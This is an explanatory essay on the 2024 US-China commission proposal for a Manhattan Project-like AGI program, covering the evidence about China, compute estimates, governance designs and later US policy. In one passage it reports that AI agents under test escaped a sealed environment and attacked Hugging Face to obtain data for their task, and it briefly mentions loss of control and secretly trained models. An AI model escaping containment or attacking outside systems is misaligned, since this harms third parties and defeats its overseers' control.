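Most of the commission's hearings were about other subjects. The most relevant hearing took place on February 1, 2024, and the commission published the transcript as *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). Three of the nine witnesses spoke mainly about AI, and the others covered quantum technology, biotechnology, batteries and Chinese equipment in American networks.

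Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who co-chaired the hearing, opened by arguing that China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if its workers became equally productive, its economy could be four times as large, and perhaps its military too. He concluded that "parity means the West is losing" and that the goal should be "technology dominance". He described AI as "a factory for intelligence" that could solve any puzzle. This is fairly close to the idea of AGI, though he did not use the term in his opening statement or ask for a crash program.

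Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, then gave a more cautious account of China's military AI. He testified that Beijing considered AI essential to its plans and was doing a great deal of research, but that there was little public evidence of its armed forces using AI systems at scale. Chinese drones still relied heavily on human operators. He thought corruption, rivalry between agencies, a shortage of trained people and American limits on technology exports could all hold China back, and he expected the first military gains from AI to be gradual. He said none of this was a reason for complacency.

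Ngor Luong, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described how the Chinese state pays for commercial AI. One of its main tools is the government guidance fund, in which the state puts up 20% to 30% of the money and hopes private investors will supply the rest. In practice, the other investors are often state-owned companies and banks, and much of the money never reaches a productive project. Luong did find that Chinese leaders wanted "a first-mover advantage" and aimed to make China the global center for AI by 2030. These goals are evidence of ambition, but a country can aim to lead the AI industry without trying to build AGI.

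Neither Stokes nor Luong recommended a crash program. Stokes wanted narrow limits on China's access to technology, well-tested American military AI, international rules, talks with Beijing and better intelligence on what China was doing. Luong wanted regular, evidence-based assessments of Chinese technology, more carefully drawn restrictions on American investment, and closer coordination with allies. Both thought the government needed to know more, and Stokes told the commissioners that policymakers were "still getting up to speed" on what the technologies were and had yet to work out what to do about them.

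The commissioners also heard a little about the dangers of AI. Commissioner Aaron Friedberg asked whether Chinese military writers discussed the risks of autonomous weapons. Stokes answered that Chinese experts recognized both the catastrophic risks of AI and the danger that an autonomous vehicle might start an unintended crisis. He thought Beijing wanted to choose when a crisis began, and so had a reason to avoid systems that might start one by accident. Michelle Rozo, vice chair of a national commission on biotechnology, warned that AI models trained on biological data might one day help create new pathogens, and recommended guardrails.

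If Chinese leaders distrust machines they cannot predict, they may be slower to hand power to an AGI, which would weaken the case for rushing. But Stokes also said they might trust a machine more than their own officers.

The idea for the program seems to have come from Michael Kuiken, a commissioner who later said that he had put it to his colleagues. He was not yet listed as a member in February, so he had apparently not joined when the commission held its main hearing on AI. The transcript of that hearing names seven commissioners, while the commission's *May 23 2024 Hearing Transcript* (2024) names all twelve who went on to approve the report. The other five could have read the February testimony.

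### What the report says about China

The recommendation comes from the report's third chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*. The chapter opens with the commission's claim that whichever country leads in key technologies, "particularly those with first mover advantages", will tip the balance of power in its favor. This is the closest thing to a premise for the AGI program, but it is about technologies in general, and the reader has to assume that AGI is one of those in which coming first matters most.

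The commission describes China's aims in AI. In 2017, two months after a Google program beat China's best player at the board game Go, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. In 2024 the premier announced an "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the rest of the economy. China also wanted to stop depending on foreign chips and to use AI in drones, military decision-making and propaganda.

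By one estimate, state-led investment in China's chip industry passed $150 billion in the decade to March 2024. Another program was building data centers in western China, where land and power are cheap, with about $6 billion from the government and more than $28 billion from other sources. A country would need chips and data centers to build AGI, but it would also need them for a modern cloud industry, and the commission presents the data centers as infrastructure for advanced technology and the wider digital economy.

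The chapter also mentions Project 596, a Chinese version of the Manhattan Project that produced the country's first atomic bomb in 1964. The commission cites it as an early example of the state concentrating its resources on a technology, a practice that continued with national research programs in the 1980s and 1990s. This history shows that Beijing knows how to run a crash program, but not that it had started one for AGI.

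On most of the ingredients of AI, the commission found the United States ahead:

| Ingredient | What the commission reported in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chinese companies about five years behind in mass production of the most advanced processors |
| Cloud computing | Three American companies with 67% of the world market, three Chinese companies with about 8% |
| AI models | Chinese companies one to two years behind by some estimates, though two Chinese models had roughly matched GPT-4 on some measures |
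| Data | Advantages on both sides |

These findings describe a competition that the United States was mostly winning with private companies and export controls. A leading country can still be right to worry about losing its lead, especially if its rival is improving quickly, but the commission did not explain why the existing approach would fail for AGI or why a government program would do better.

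The report's account of Chinese innovation raises a further problem for the recommendation. It lists the "inefficiencies inherent in its state-directed innovation system" among China's weaknesses, and cites research by Luong and her colleagues finding that most guidance funds fall short of their goals. The Manhattan Project may have been wasteful too, and may have succeeded because it had a single clear target and competent managers, but the recommendation specifies neither.

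When the commission discusses "safe" Chinese AI, it is partly describing censorship. Chinese companies must test whether their models give acceptable answers to between 20,000 and 70,000 questions, and must submit thousands more that the models will refuse, about half of them on political topics. These rules have little to do with whether people could control an AGI, but the commission thought they might hold Chinese models back.

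### How the commissioners explained it

When the report came out, Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was critical to take the Chinese "extremely seriously". Early in 2025, Kuiken and Randall Schriver, by then the commission's vice chair, gave Axios a fuller explanation.

Kuiken said that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover". He imagined the program as a set of contracts with AI companies, and said the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project had both worked through contracts with industry. DuPont did build the Manhattan Project's plutonium plants, but the Army chose the sites, set the schedule and controlled the information, and the government owned what the project produced. "Manhattan Project-like" could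 therefore mean anything from a large government purchase to a state takeover.

He said he had persuaded his colleagues by telling them to expect that China might suddenly turn out to be more advanced than they believed, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover it. By the time of the interview, he could point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model had just startled American investors and officials.

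Kuiken had a reasonable point, because intelligence agencies do miss things. The Soviet Union, for example, built an atomic bomb years sooner than American officials expected. But his standard is hard to satisfy as a rule for making policy. If evidence of a Chinese program would justify a race, and a lack of evidence might only mean that the surprise was still to come, then nothing the agencies found could count against racing. Leslie Groves had been as hard to satisfy about the German bomb, but his country was at war and he had some evidence to weigh. Stokes had drawn the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty and wanted better intelligence first.

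Schriver did not think the new Trump administration was "completely allergic" to regulation, and said he would be more worried if the country were "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

### Was there evidence that China was racing?

Lovely objected mainly to Helberg's claim that China was racing to build AGI. He went through the 793-page report and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States build it. He found no evidence for Helberg's claim, and he complained that Reuters had printed it unchallenged. He compared the episode to the missile gap of the late 1950s.

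Lovely also argued that China's 2017 plan looked like ordinary industrial policy. It set a 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry, about $138 billion at the exchange rate the commission used. A commercial forecast he cited put China's AI market that year at $155 billion, slightly above the plan's target. A government that thought it was about to build machines smarter than people would presumably have set a higher target. He added that Beijing had regulated AI early and that President Xi Jinping had recently called for more dialogue about it, though he warned that leaders have reasons to exaggerate how cooperative they are.

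The commission also made technical mistakes. It referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. ChatGPT is an application, and it launched with a model called GPT-3.5. The commission also called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model", and wrote that generative AI models "can transmit algorithms into text", a phrase with little meaning. Lovely took these mistakes as signs that nobody with a basic knowledge of AI had read the draft.

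One reader replied that the errors were unimportant because someone who understands very little of the detail can still see that AGI would matter enormously, and many experts thought it could arrive soon. The reader also thought a public statement from 2017 was useless as a guide to what Chinese leaders privately wanted seven years later, after almost everybody had changed their minds about AI. Lovely answered that he had also cited more recent evidence, and he thought it significant that a commission devoted to China had found nothing to support the claim.

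Errors like "ChatGPT-3" do not weaken the case for the program, since the commission could get a product's name wrong and still be right about China. They do matter a little, because the commission gave so little argument for its first recommendation that it was asking Congress to trust its judgment. The definition of AGI is a more serious problem because AGI is the goal of the whole program.

Lovely makes the stronger case on the evidence about China. The reader did not dispute his central point, and wrote that most people who follow the question believed China had not been racing towards AGI. The two differed mainly over how much weight to put on old documents. The reader added that an American race might persuade China to start racing.

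One weakness in Lovely's inference from the commission's silence is that the public report may not contain everything the commissioners knew. They received classified briefings and can put what they learn in a classified annex. But Helberg did not cite secret evidence, and Kuiken advised his colleagues to act without waiting for the intelligence agencies, which would be odd advice if the agencies had already found a Chinese AGI program. The published record supports the claim that China wanted to lead in AI and was spending heavily on it. Helberg's claim went further, and the commission had not shown that it was true by November 2024.

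### Did warnings about AI influence the commissioners?

One possible explanation is that the commissioners had heard that AI might be as dangerous as the atomic bomb and concluded that America should have it first. Some circumstances fit. Aschenbrenner's essay, which forecast an AGI Manhattan Project, had been circulating in Washington since June. Helberg was also an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp. At least the commissioners at the February hearing had heard Stokes mention catastrophic risk.

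None of this shows what persuaded them. There is no public record of the discussion in which Kuiken proposed the program, and neither he nor Helberg is on record as crediting Karp, Aschenbrenner or the extinction statement. The phrase "Manhattan Project" proves little by itself, because American politicians have long used it for any big, urgent effort.

The most direct evidence comes from the Axios interview, in which the interviewer asked whether the commissioners thought the concern that people could lose control of AGI was real, and how they had factored it in. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. He then acknowledged "definitely risks along the way", which the country would have to confront.

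Kuiken's first answer is about which government would own an AGI, but the question was whether any government could control one. If the system escaped its makers, it would matter much less whose laboratory it came from. His reply resembles Karp's argument that the more dangerous a technology is, the stronger the reason to have it before a rival does. But Kuiken was responding to a concern somebody else had raised, more than two months after the report came out, and he did not say that the commission had discussed it before then. When he described what he had told his colleagues, he talked about being surprised by China.

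## What would a Manhattan Project for AGI consist of?

The commission left the details of its program to the executive branch. The fullest estimate of how large such a program could become is *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Berg and Ho assume that the US government starts the project, pools private companies' computing power, and spends about the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. They do not recommend or predict such a project.

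### Money and chips

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of calculations that go into it. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. Berg and Ho estimate the largest run a national project could complete by the end of 2027 as follows:

1. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US output in its peak year, which would now be about $122 billion. NASA took about 0.8% at the height of Apollo, or $244 billion. They use the larger figure and assume the government spends it every year for three years.
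2. A fifth of the money goes on costs other than hardware. The rest buys chips at the price of Nvidia's H100, which performs about 22 billion operations a second for each dollar spent. They assume that figure improves by 30% a year.
3. All the chips work on one model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). They run at 40% of their theoretical speed, and a less precise form of arithmetic doubles the number of operations.

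The product of these figures is 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2, or about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

As a check, they projected how many chips Nvidia would sell to American buyers even without a national project if its revenue kept growing on trend. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their main figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lies between the two estimates. It is about 500 times the largest training run known in July 2025, and they thought a national project could reach that scale about two years early. A run of that size would imply a model roughly ten times larger than Leopold Aschenbrenner expected in *Situational Awareness* from a data center of the same period.

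The $244 billion figure is high because it counts all of NASA's spending, not just Apollo's. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020), a paper on how governments might recognize that AGI was within reach, puts Apollo's peak at about 0.4% of GDP, the same as the Manhattan Project's.

In the first calculation, the government brings new money, while in the second it takes over most of the chips that companies were going to buy, many of which would have served paying customers. Berg and Ho leave out the effect of the extra demand on prices. If the government spent $244 billion a year on top of the companies' own orders, it would largely be bidding against them for chips from the same Taiwanese factories, so a real project would probably look more like the second calculation.

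### Electricity and legal powers

Berg and Ho estimate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts if they were all in one place, compared with New York City's average use of 5.7 gigawatts. An earlier Epoch report found that a power plant of more than 3 gigawatts normally takes about five years to build, but Berg and Ho think the government could avoid this delay. Developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the project could claim most of it. It could also expand the data center sites at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, and draw on nearby power plants.

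They conclude that chips would limit the project more than electricity would. Their estimate of 7.4 gigawatts may be too low, though, because they factor in the 40% utilization rate, and a chip running at 40% of its theoretical maximum arithmetic speed can still draw most of its rated power.

For legal authority, they rely on the Defense Production Act, which also underlies the DX rating. They note that the government invoked it more than 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic. Their claim that it lets the government requisition power generation is probably too strong, because Congress let the act's requisition powers lapse in 1953. The remaining powers are mainly to put some orders ahead of others and to allocate scarce materials.

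The wartime government also forced homeowners off the land it wanted. A peacetime project would meet more resistance. *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan*, a September 2026 article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, notes that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing populist Steve Bannon both oppose the unchecked spread of data centers in local communities.

### The companies already spend more

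The largest American cloud and AI companies have committed to invest between $660 billion and $725 billion in 2026, according to La Nación. The newspaper puts the total cost of the Manhattan Project at about $36 billion in today's money, so the companies spend that much every 19 days.

Adjusting only for inflation understates the bomb's cost, because the American economy was much smaller in the 1940s, so share of output is a better measure. If $122 billion is 0.4% of US output, the companies are spending a little over 2%, more than five times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. Some of that money pays for things other than AI, and the total is spread across several rivals, but even half of it would be well above the wartime share.

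Company spending has overtaken part of Berg and Ho's 2025 estimate, which considered the effect of spending $244 billion a year. The companies will spend nearly three times that in 2026. The estimate also assumed three years of purchases before the end of 2027, so a government that started now would have to rely on chips the companies had already bought.

It has also overtaken Levin and Maas's definition. They described a Manhattan-scale effort as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which only a few of the richest states could afford. They put the cost at around $80 billion a year.

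### What a state would add

If money is no longer scarce, a government could contribute mainly by putting the country's AI computing power under one organization. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power as it would otherwise have, even without new power plants. They think this consolidation alone would bring progress forward by about a year.

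Some delays would remain however much the government spent. Before a very large run, researchers train a series of smaller models to find out what might go wrong, and they have to wait for the results of each test. Berg and Ho think this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. They also point out that a war, for example over Taiwan, might prompt a national project but would make it harder for Nvidia to supply the chips.

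A government can also pay for things that don't earn a return, such as security measures that are slow and expensive. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. If this is even partly true, an extra year of progress is worth less than it seems, because China may get some of it.

It would be harder to recruit people the way the Manhattan Project did. Martin and Halina, a historian and a philosopher of science, explain in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that many of Europe's best physicists had fled to the United States in the 1930s, and that the war then let the government direct almost everyone with relevant skills to work on the bomb. AI researchers work for competing companies, and the government has no comparable power over them. Levin and Maas argue, however, that an AGI project would not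 need a remote laboratory, because computing work can be spread across many sites and the state could secretly support private companies.

Some of the people the project needed might object to its purpose. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a document asking the government to build the technical means to slow down automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, La Nación reports. The government would be asking them to do nearly the opposite of what they had just requested. They might still join, since most of Joseph Rotblat's colleagues stayed at Los Alamos, whatever doubts they had.

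### One project or several?

Merging the companies' resources accounts for about one of the two years that Berg and Ho think a national project could gain. But in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organization Forethought guesses, with great uncertainty, that a single project would probably be worse than several, mainly because it would concentrate power.

Competition between Western companies can push them to neglect safety, and a single project would remove most of that competition. Forethought thinks the benefit might be modest, because teams inside one project can still compete with each other and regulation could restrain separate companies. Rivals also have reasons to examine each other's models and to publish safety research to look more responsible.

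The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power could give the United States a larger lead, which it could use to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan. A merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, pausing might be politically harder, even with a comfortable lead.

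How much merging the American projects would extend the US lead over China is very uncertain, because it depends on how China responds. La Nación reports that the US government puts the best Chinese models about nine months behind. If the merger saved a year and China did nothing, the lead would more than double. If China sped up by the same amount, the lead would stay the same and both countries would reach the dangerous stage sooner. Forethought expects something closer to the second result, but it gives little evidence about how Beijing would react.

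A single AGI project would have fewer systems for spies to attack and could draw on the government's best defenses. It would also be a more valuable target, and enemies might attack it earlier, before its defenses were ready. A very large project might have more employees and buildings to protect than several small ones combined. Forethought suggests a single project would be better at protecting models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the resources to keep trying and would have a stronger motive. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several projects, but admits it has no special expertise here.

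Forethought's argument about power is stronger. With several projects, outsiders can buy advanced AI from competing sellers, and rival experts can notice if one developer is doing something wrong. If there were only one project, closely tied to the government, fewer people could detect a model that someone had secretly trained to obey a small group. Congress could require the project to sell access and submit to outside checks, but a later government could drop those policies, whereas a company with competitors must keep selling to survive.

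Today's private development of AGI also gives a few people a great deal of power. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) contrasts the heads of AI companies, who answer to investors, with a president, whom voters elect and Congress can impeach. A government takeover would put AGI under people with a democratic mandate, but it would also remove the rival companies that now limit one another. Which arrangement is worse probably depends on how well Congress and the courts could supervise the project, and Congress hardly supervised the original Manhattan Project.

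Some advocates think a merger will happen anyway, because training will become too expensive for more than one project. Forethought doubts this, because if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs.

### Who would own the result?

The government owned the bombs that the Manhattan Project built, and nobody else could legally buy one. An AGI could have many owners and users, and several proposals try to divide the work between the government and AI companies.

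Forethought discusses one design in which the central project would run only safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training. The project would have to share models almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Another design keeps several projects but requires a central body to approve any much larger training run. In January 2026 Forethought published *The International AGI Project Series*, working papers on AGI as a joint project of several governments, though it does not plan to continue most of that work.

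The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* uses the name for a quite different program, in which participating companies would get security clearances to work on the riskiest research, called "Red" projects. Every AI company under US jurisdiction would have to disclose medium- and high-risk work. The government would gain detailed knowledge of the industry without owning it. This might suit a government worried about accidents better than one that wanted to reach AGI first.

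### Was the science ready?

Martin and Halina, writing in 2019, thought the Manhattan Project succeeded because the hard scientific work was already done by 1942, so its managers could spend their money on engineering. AI researchers, by contrast, did not understand the principles of intelligence, so a crash program would be a much riskier investment.

They make the bomb sound a little easier than it was, since nobody had achieved a chain reaction by early 1942. But the project's scientists knew what they needed to make and why it would explode.

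Levin and Maas describe this difference in terms of a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. They argue that even if the United States had spent 40% of its output on military nuclear physics in 1932, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what the parts were. Once a field has enough surface area, which they call being on a "runway", a government can buy rapid progress.

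A government can also misjudge whether researchers know enough to build AGI. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on a program that Levin and Maas describe as an early attempt at AGI, at a time when researchers had only a primitive idea of what it would take.

They list six signs that the runway has arrived:

- Researchers have broken the remaining problem into known parts.
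- They can predict how much progress a given amount of computing power or data will buy.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights.
- They can try several approaches at once.
- Tests give quick results.
- Companies and governments behave as if AGI is close.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the field was probably not yet at the point where a Manhattan Project could produce AGI, partly because no AI lab had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year. AI companies now spend far more than that. Progress also depends much more on equipment than it did then, and researchers can predict some of the gains from more computing power fairly well. The other signs of readiness are less clear. Researchers have no agreed list of what remains to be done, and tests at the largest scale are slow. Levin and Maas also acknowledge that investors can all be wrong together.

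The field therefore looks much more like nuclear physics in 1942 than it did when these papers appeared. But companies got this far largely without the understanding that Martin and Halina thought they would need. Engineers can make models more capable without being able to explain how they work, whereas physicists understood the bomb much better before they built it.

This matters for a crash program because money speeds up some kinds of work more than others. If making models more capable mainly takes chips and electricity, while controlling them still depends on a few difficult insights, a government could speed up capability work a lot but control work only a little. Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the American lead for safety work would then need a longer lead than he supposed.

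### How would anyone know it was finished?

The commission's definition of AGI left it unclear when the project would be complete. Martin and Halina doubt that anyone could set a clear endpoint yet, because researchers do not agree on how they would recognize AGI.

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, and welcomed his audience to the era of AGI. Later that month, War on the Rocks wrote that the latest models did not yet show advanced levels of human intelligence. Officials running an AGI project would have had to decide which view to accept.

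A program could choose a narrower goal, such as an AI system that does a specified kind of military planning better than the best officers. Martin and Halina accept that such goals are usually clear, but say that the government would then be running many separate projects instead of one race to AGI. Like Maxwell Tabarrok, they think AI as a whole is closer to electricity. But they stress that the grid grew piece by piece amid arguments about who should control it, and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

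### Can a project be secret and sell its product?

The Army could keep the bomb secret partly because it had nothing to sell, but AI companies make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models. A 2026 Foreign Affairs article, which Minval Politika published in Russian and Digi24 summarized in Romanian, argues that nuclear technology has fairly limited uses, while AI is spreading into almost every part of the economy. Inspectors can also track and count nuclear material much more easily than a model, which anyone with the file can copy.

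A company can sell access to a model while keeping the weights on its own computers and its training methods secret. But rivals can still see what is possible from how customers use the model, and a competitor can train a cheaper model on its answers. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb test. La Nación reports that Chinese labs are taking less and less time to match American models.

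Companies sometimes hold models back. Anthropic at first shared its Claude Mythos 5 model only with a limited group, so that its members could fix weaknesses in their computer systems, and OpenAI recently delayed its most advanced model. A state project could hold models back for longer, but it would have to replace the lost revenue. It would also be hard to hide, since a single site would use more electricity than New York City.

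Los Alamos needed protection against spies, and an AGI site would also need protection against its own models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a sealed computing environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information they needed for their task. Clearances and fences would not have prevented this.

The sales also make AI development harder to stop. The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that "political economy" is the main difference between today's AI race and the Manhattan Project. In his Financial Times column, which Al Bayan published in Arabic, he calls the bomb project a model of state industrial policy, while AI grew out of the commercial search and advertising business. Technology companies first paid for AI from their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as costs rose. He repeats a colleague's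 remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

A state project might therefore be easier to stop in one way, because its budget would not depend on investors expecting AGI to make them rich. But the companies would still owe money on data centers they had already built, and the government would have to compensate them or let some fail.

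## What have Washington and Beijing done since the recommendation?

Two years after the commission's report, the United States has no public program to build AGI, though American companies are racing each other to build it. Congress does not appear to have funded such a program, and the Pentagon does not appear to have given AI the DX rating the commission wanted.

### What Congress did with the idea

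When two commissioners explained the recommendation in February 2025, Axios reported broad bipartisan support for outcompeting China, but said the White House and Congress had little interest in regulating AI companies. Politicians who think the companies will beat China if left alone have little reason to put the government in charge.

Congress has mostly asked for studies. In the defense act it passed in December 2025, it told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI, including AGI and rival countries' efforts to reach it. In June 2026 Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, tried to go further. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" inside the Pentagon that would, among other duties, "assess the value" of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI.

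Under Harrigan's amendment, officials would have to examine the project's chain of command, size, location and staffing, how to keep out Chinese spies, and what to do in an emergency. The commission had skipped nearly all of these questions. The Pentagon would also define several tiers of AGI and set up a team to track China's progress towards it. Harrigan also wanted officials to consider borrowing from the rules for nuclear secrets. American law treats information about how to design a nuclear weapon as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out, and a similar rule for AI would cover much of the companies' research.

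House members can submit amendments that never come to a vote, so the text is evidence only of what one congressman wanted. But he supports preparing for AGI, and 19 months after the commission asked Congress to fund a program, he was asking the Pentagon to find out whether one would be worth having.

By late 2026 Congress was focused more on chip exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties were trying to attach export restrictions to the year-end defense bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely.

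These lawmakers were partly reacting to the administration, which had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Leslie Groves, by contrast, tried to buy up the world's uranium ore to keep it from rivals. The administration would probably not have licensed the chip sales if it believed that a lead of a few months in AI could decide who dominates the world.

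Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and much of what they and their allies propose would slow AI companies down. Lau and colleagues describe plans to require reporting of AI incidents, let the government halt the release of catastrophically risky models, and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

A secret program is possible, but its demand for chips and electricity would make it hard to hide.

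### The commission's later reports

In its *2025 Report to Congress*, the commission again named ten of its recommendations as the most important. None of the nine published in full repeats the proposal for an AGI program. The first is to create a new agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. The second is in a classified annex, and the public knows only that it concerns competition with China in advanced technology. It could be about AGI, though the commission published its AGI proposal openly a year earlier.

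The commission did propose another race, asking Congress to set a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, because a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. Its reasoning is close to Michael Kuiken's argument for the AGI program. The commission "presumes that China is actively racing" to build such a machine and probably hiding its best work, and it warns that being second could do irreversible harm.

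This is better than the 2024 recommendation because the goal has a date and covers three specific uses (codebreaking, drug discovery and materials science), which would give Congress some idea of what it was funding. The commission also openly calls the Chinese race a presumption, whereas Jacob Helberg had told Reuters as a fact that China was racing towards AGI. But the presumption is as hard to disprove as Kuiken's was.

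On AI, the 2025 report focuses on access to computing power. The commission wanted tracking devices in advanced chips. It also wanted Chinese customers to rent cloud access to the most powerful chips the United States allows them to use, instead of buying the chips. An American supplier can cut off a customer who rents.

In *Two Loops* (March 2026), the commission's researchers describe a different kind of competition. They argue that China gains by spreading openly available AI models through its factories, which then produce industrial data that nobody else has. Companies need less computing power to use a model than to train one, so export controls on chips may not stop this. The paper repeats the commission's 2024 definition of AGI, but as an entry in a list of key concepts.

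Kuiken's emphasis has shifted too. In August 2026, by then the commission's vice chair, he discussed a report on how China collects and trades data. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) quotes him as saying that the report's most important recommendation was for Congress to create a national data strategy.

The commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on November 18, with a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. The report makes 30 recommendations, and Radio Free Asia's (2026) summary of the main proposals does not include a crash program. Under these proposals, Chinese AI models would need independent security checks and a time-limited permit before anyone could use them in American critical infrastructure or with sensitive personal data. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the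 sales did not use up manufacturing capacity America needed.

UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC story, reports that the commission also found that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers lag behind Nvidia, and that the United States still has a significant lead in available computing power, mainly because of its export restrictions. If that is right, existing US policy was already achieving much of what the commission wanted from a race.

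### "Manhattan Project 2" and the Genesis Mission

Officials have been quicker to use the name "Manhattan Project" than to adopt the recommended program. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, visited Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Army made uranium-235 during the Second World War. He said the country was at the start of "Manhattan Project 2", meaning the competition to lead in AI. He was there for an event where scientists from the national laboratories tried out commercial AI models, with Greg Brockman of OpenAI as a guest.

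Wright's department has mainly offered its land, supercomputers and laboratories to companies. In July 2025 it chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, for private developers to build AI data centers and power plants. Unlike the wartime Army, which had taken private land, Wright was inviting companies onto government land, so his phrase describes a contest between companies with some federal help.

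The Genesis Mission is closer to a real program. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025, with an executive order that used the language of wartime urgency. The order directs the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in one system, and to use it to train AI models for science and build AI agents that can test hypotheses. The department had to list at least 20 problems to work on, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and new materials, and to show within 270 days that the system could help with at least one.

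These projects use AI to do science. The order does not set AGI as a goal or give the government control of the companies trying to build it. Because only Congress can appropriate funds, the department has to carry out the order with whatever money Congress provides. The department's early commitments were in the hundreds of millions of dollars, while the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions.

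*AI is Trump's Manhattan Project* (Malmgren, 2026) uses the comparison as praise. Malmgren expects the mission to start a scientific revolution, and she presents the administration's wider science policy as an attempt to take control of research from a self-protective establishment. That ambition has little to do with building a weapon before an enemy does. Vannevar Bush and Groves relied on the leading physicists of their day and had no interest in overthrowing them.

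The Genesis Mission shares some features with the wartime project, including a deadline, a presidential order and the same laboratories. It could indirectly help somebody build AGI, for example by producing better chips or giving companies valuable scientific data. A foreign government that read only the order's opening paragraphs might reasonably think the order had launched something more ambitious.

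### The accord and the "Force"

Since September 2026, Trump and his officials have used "superintelligence", or SI, for what others call AI. An official body with "Super Intelligence" in its name may therefore have nothing to do with building machines far more capable than people.

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it morally binding.

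Under the accord, the companies remain rivals, promise good behavior, and are asked to supervise themselves. The accord doesn't dictate what they build, as a crash program would have, or limit what they can build, as arms control would have.

Trump said at the time that he would name someone to oversee the accord. On October 4 he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). If Clayton is that overseer, the Force would supervise the companies' projects rather than run its own. An intelligence chief might also be a natural choice to protect the companies' secrets from China, which was one of Leopold Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting the state involved. But the appointment and the Force's name are weak evidence of what it will do.

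### The talks with Beijing

At a White House summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said they had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the plan in a speech on November 10, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Each would be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings but said the countries would go on competing.

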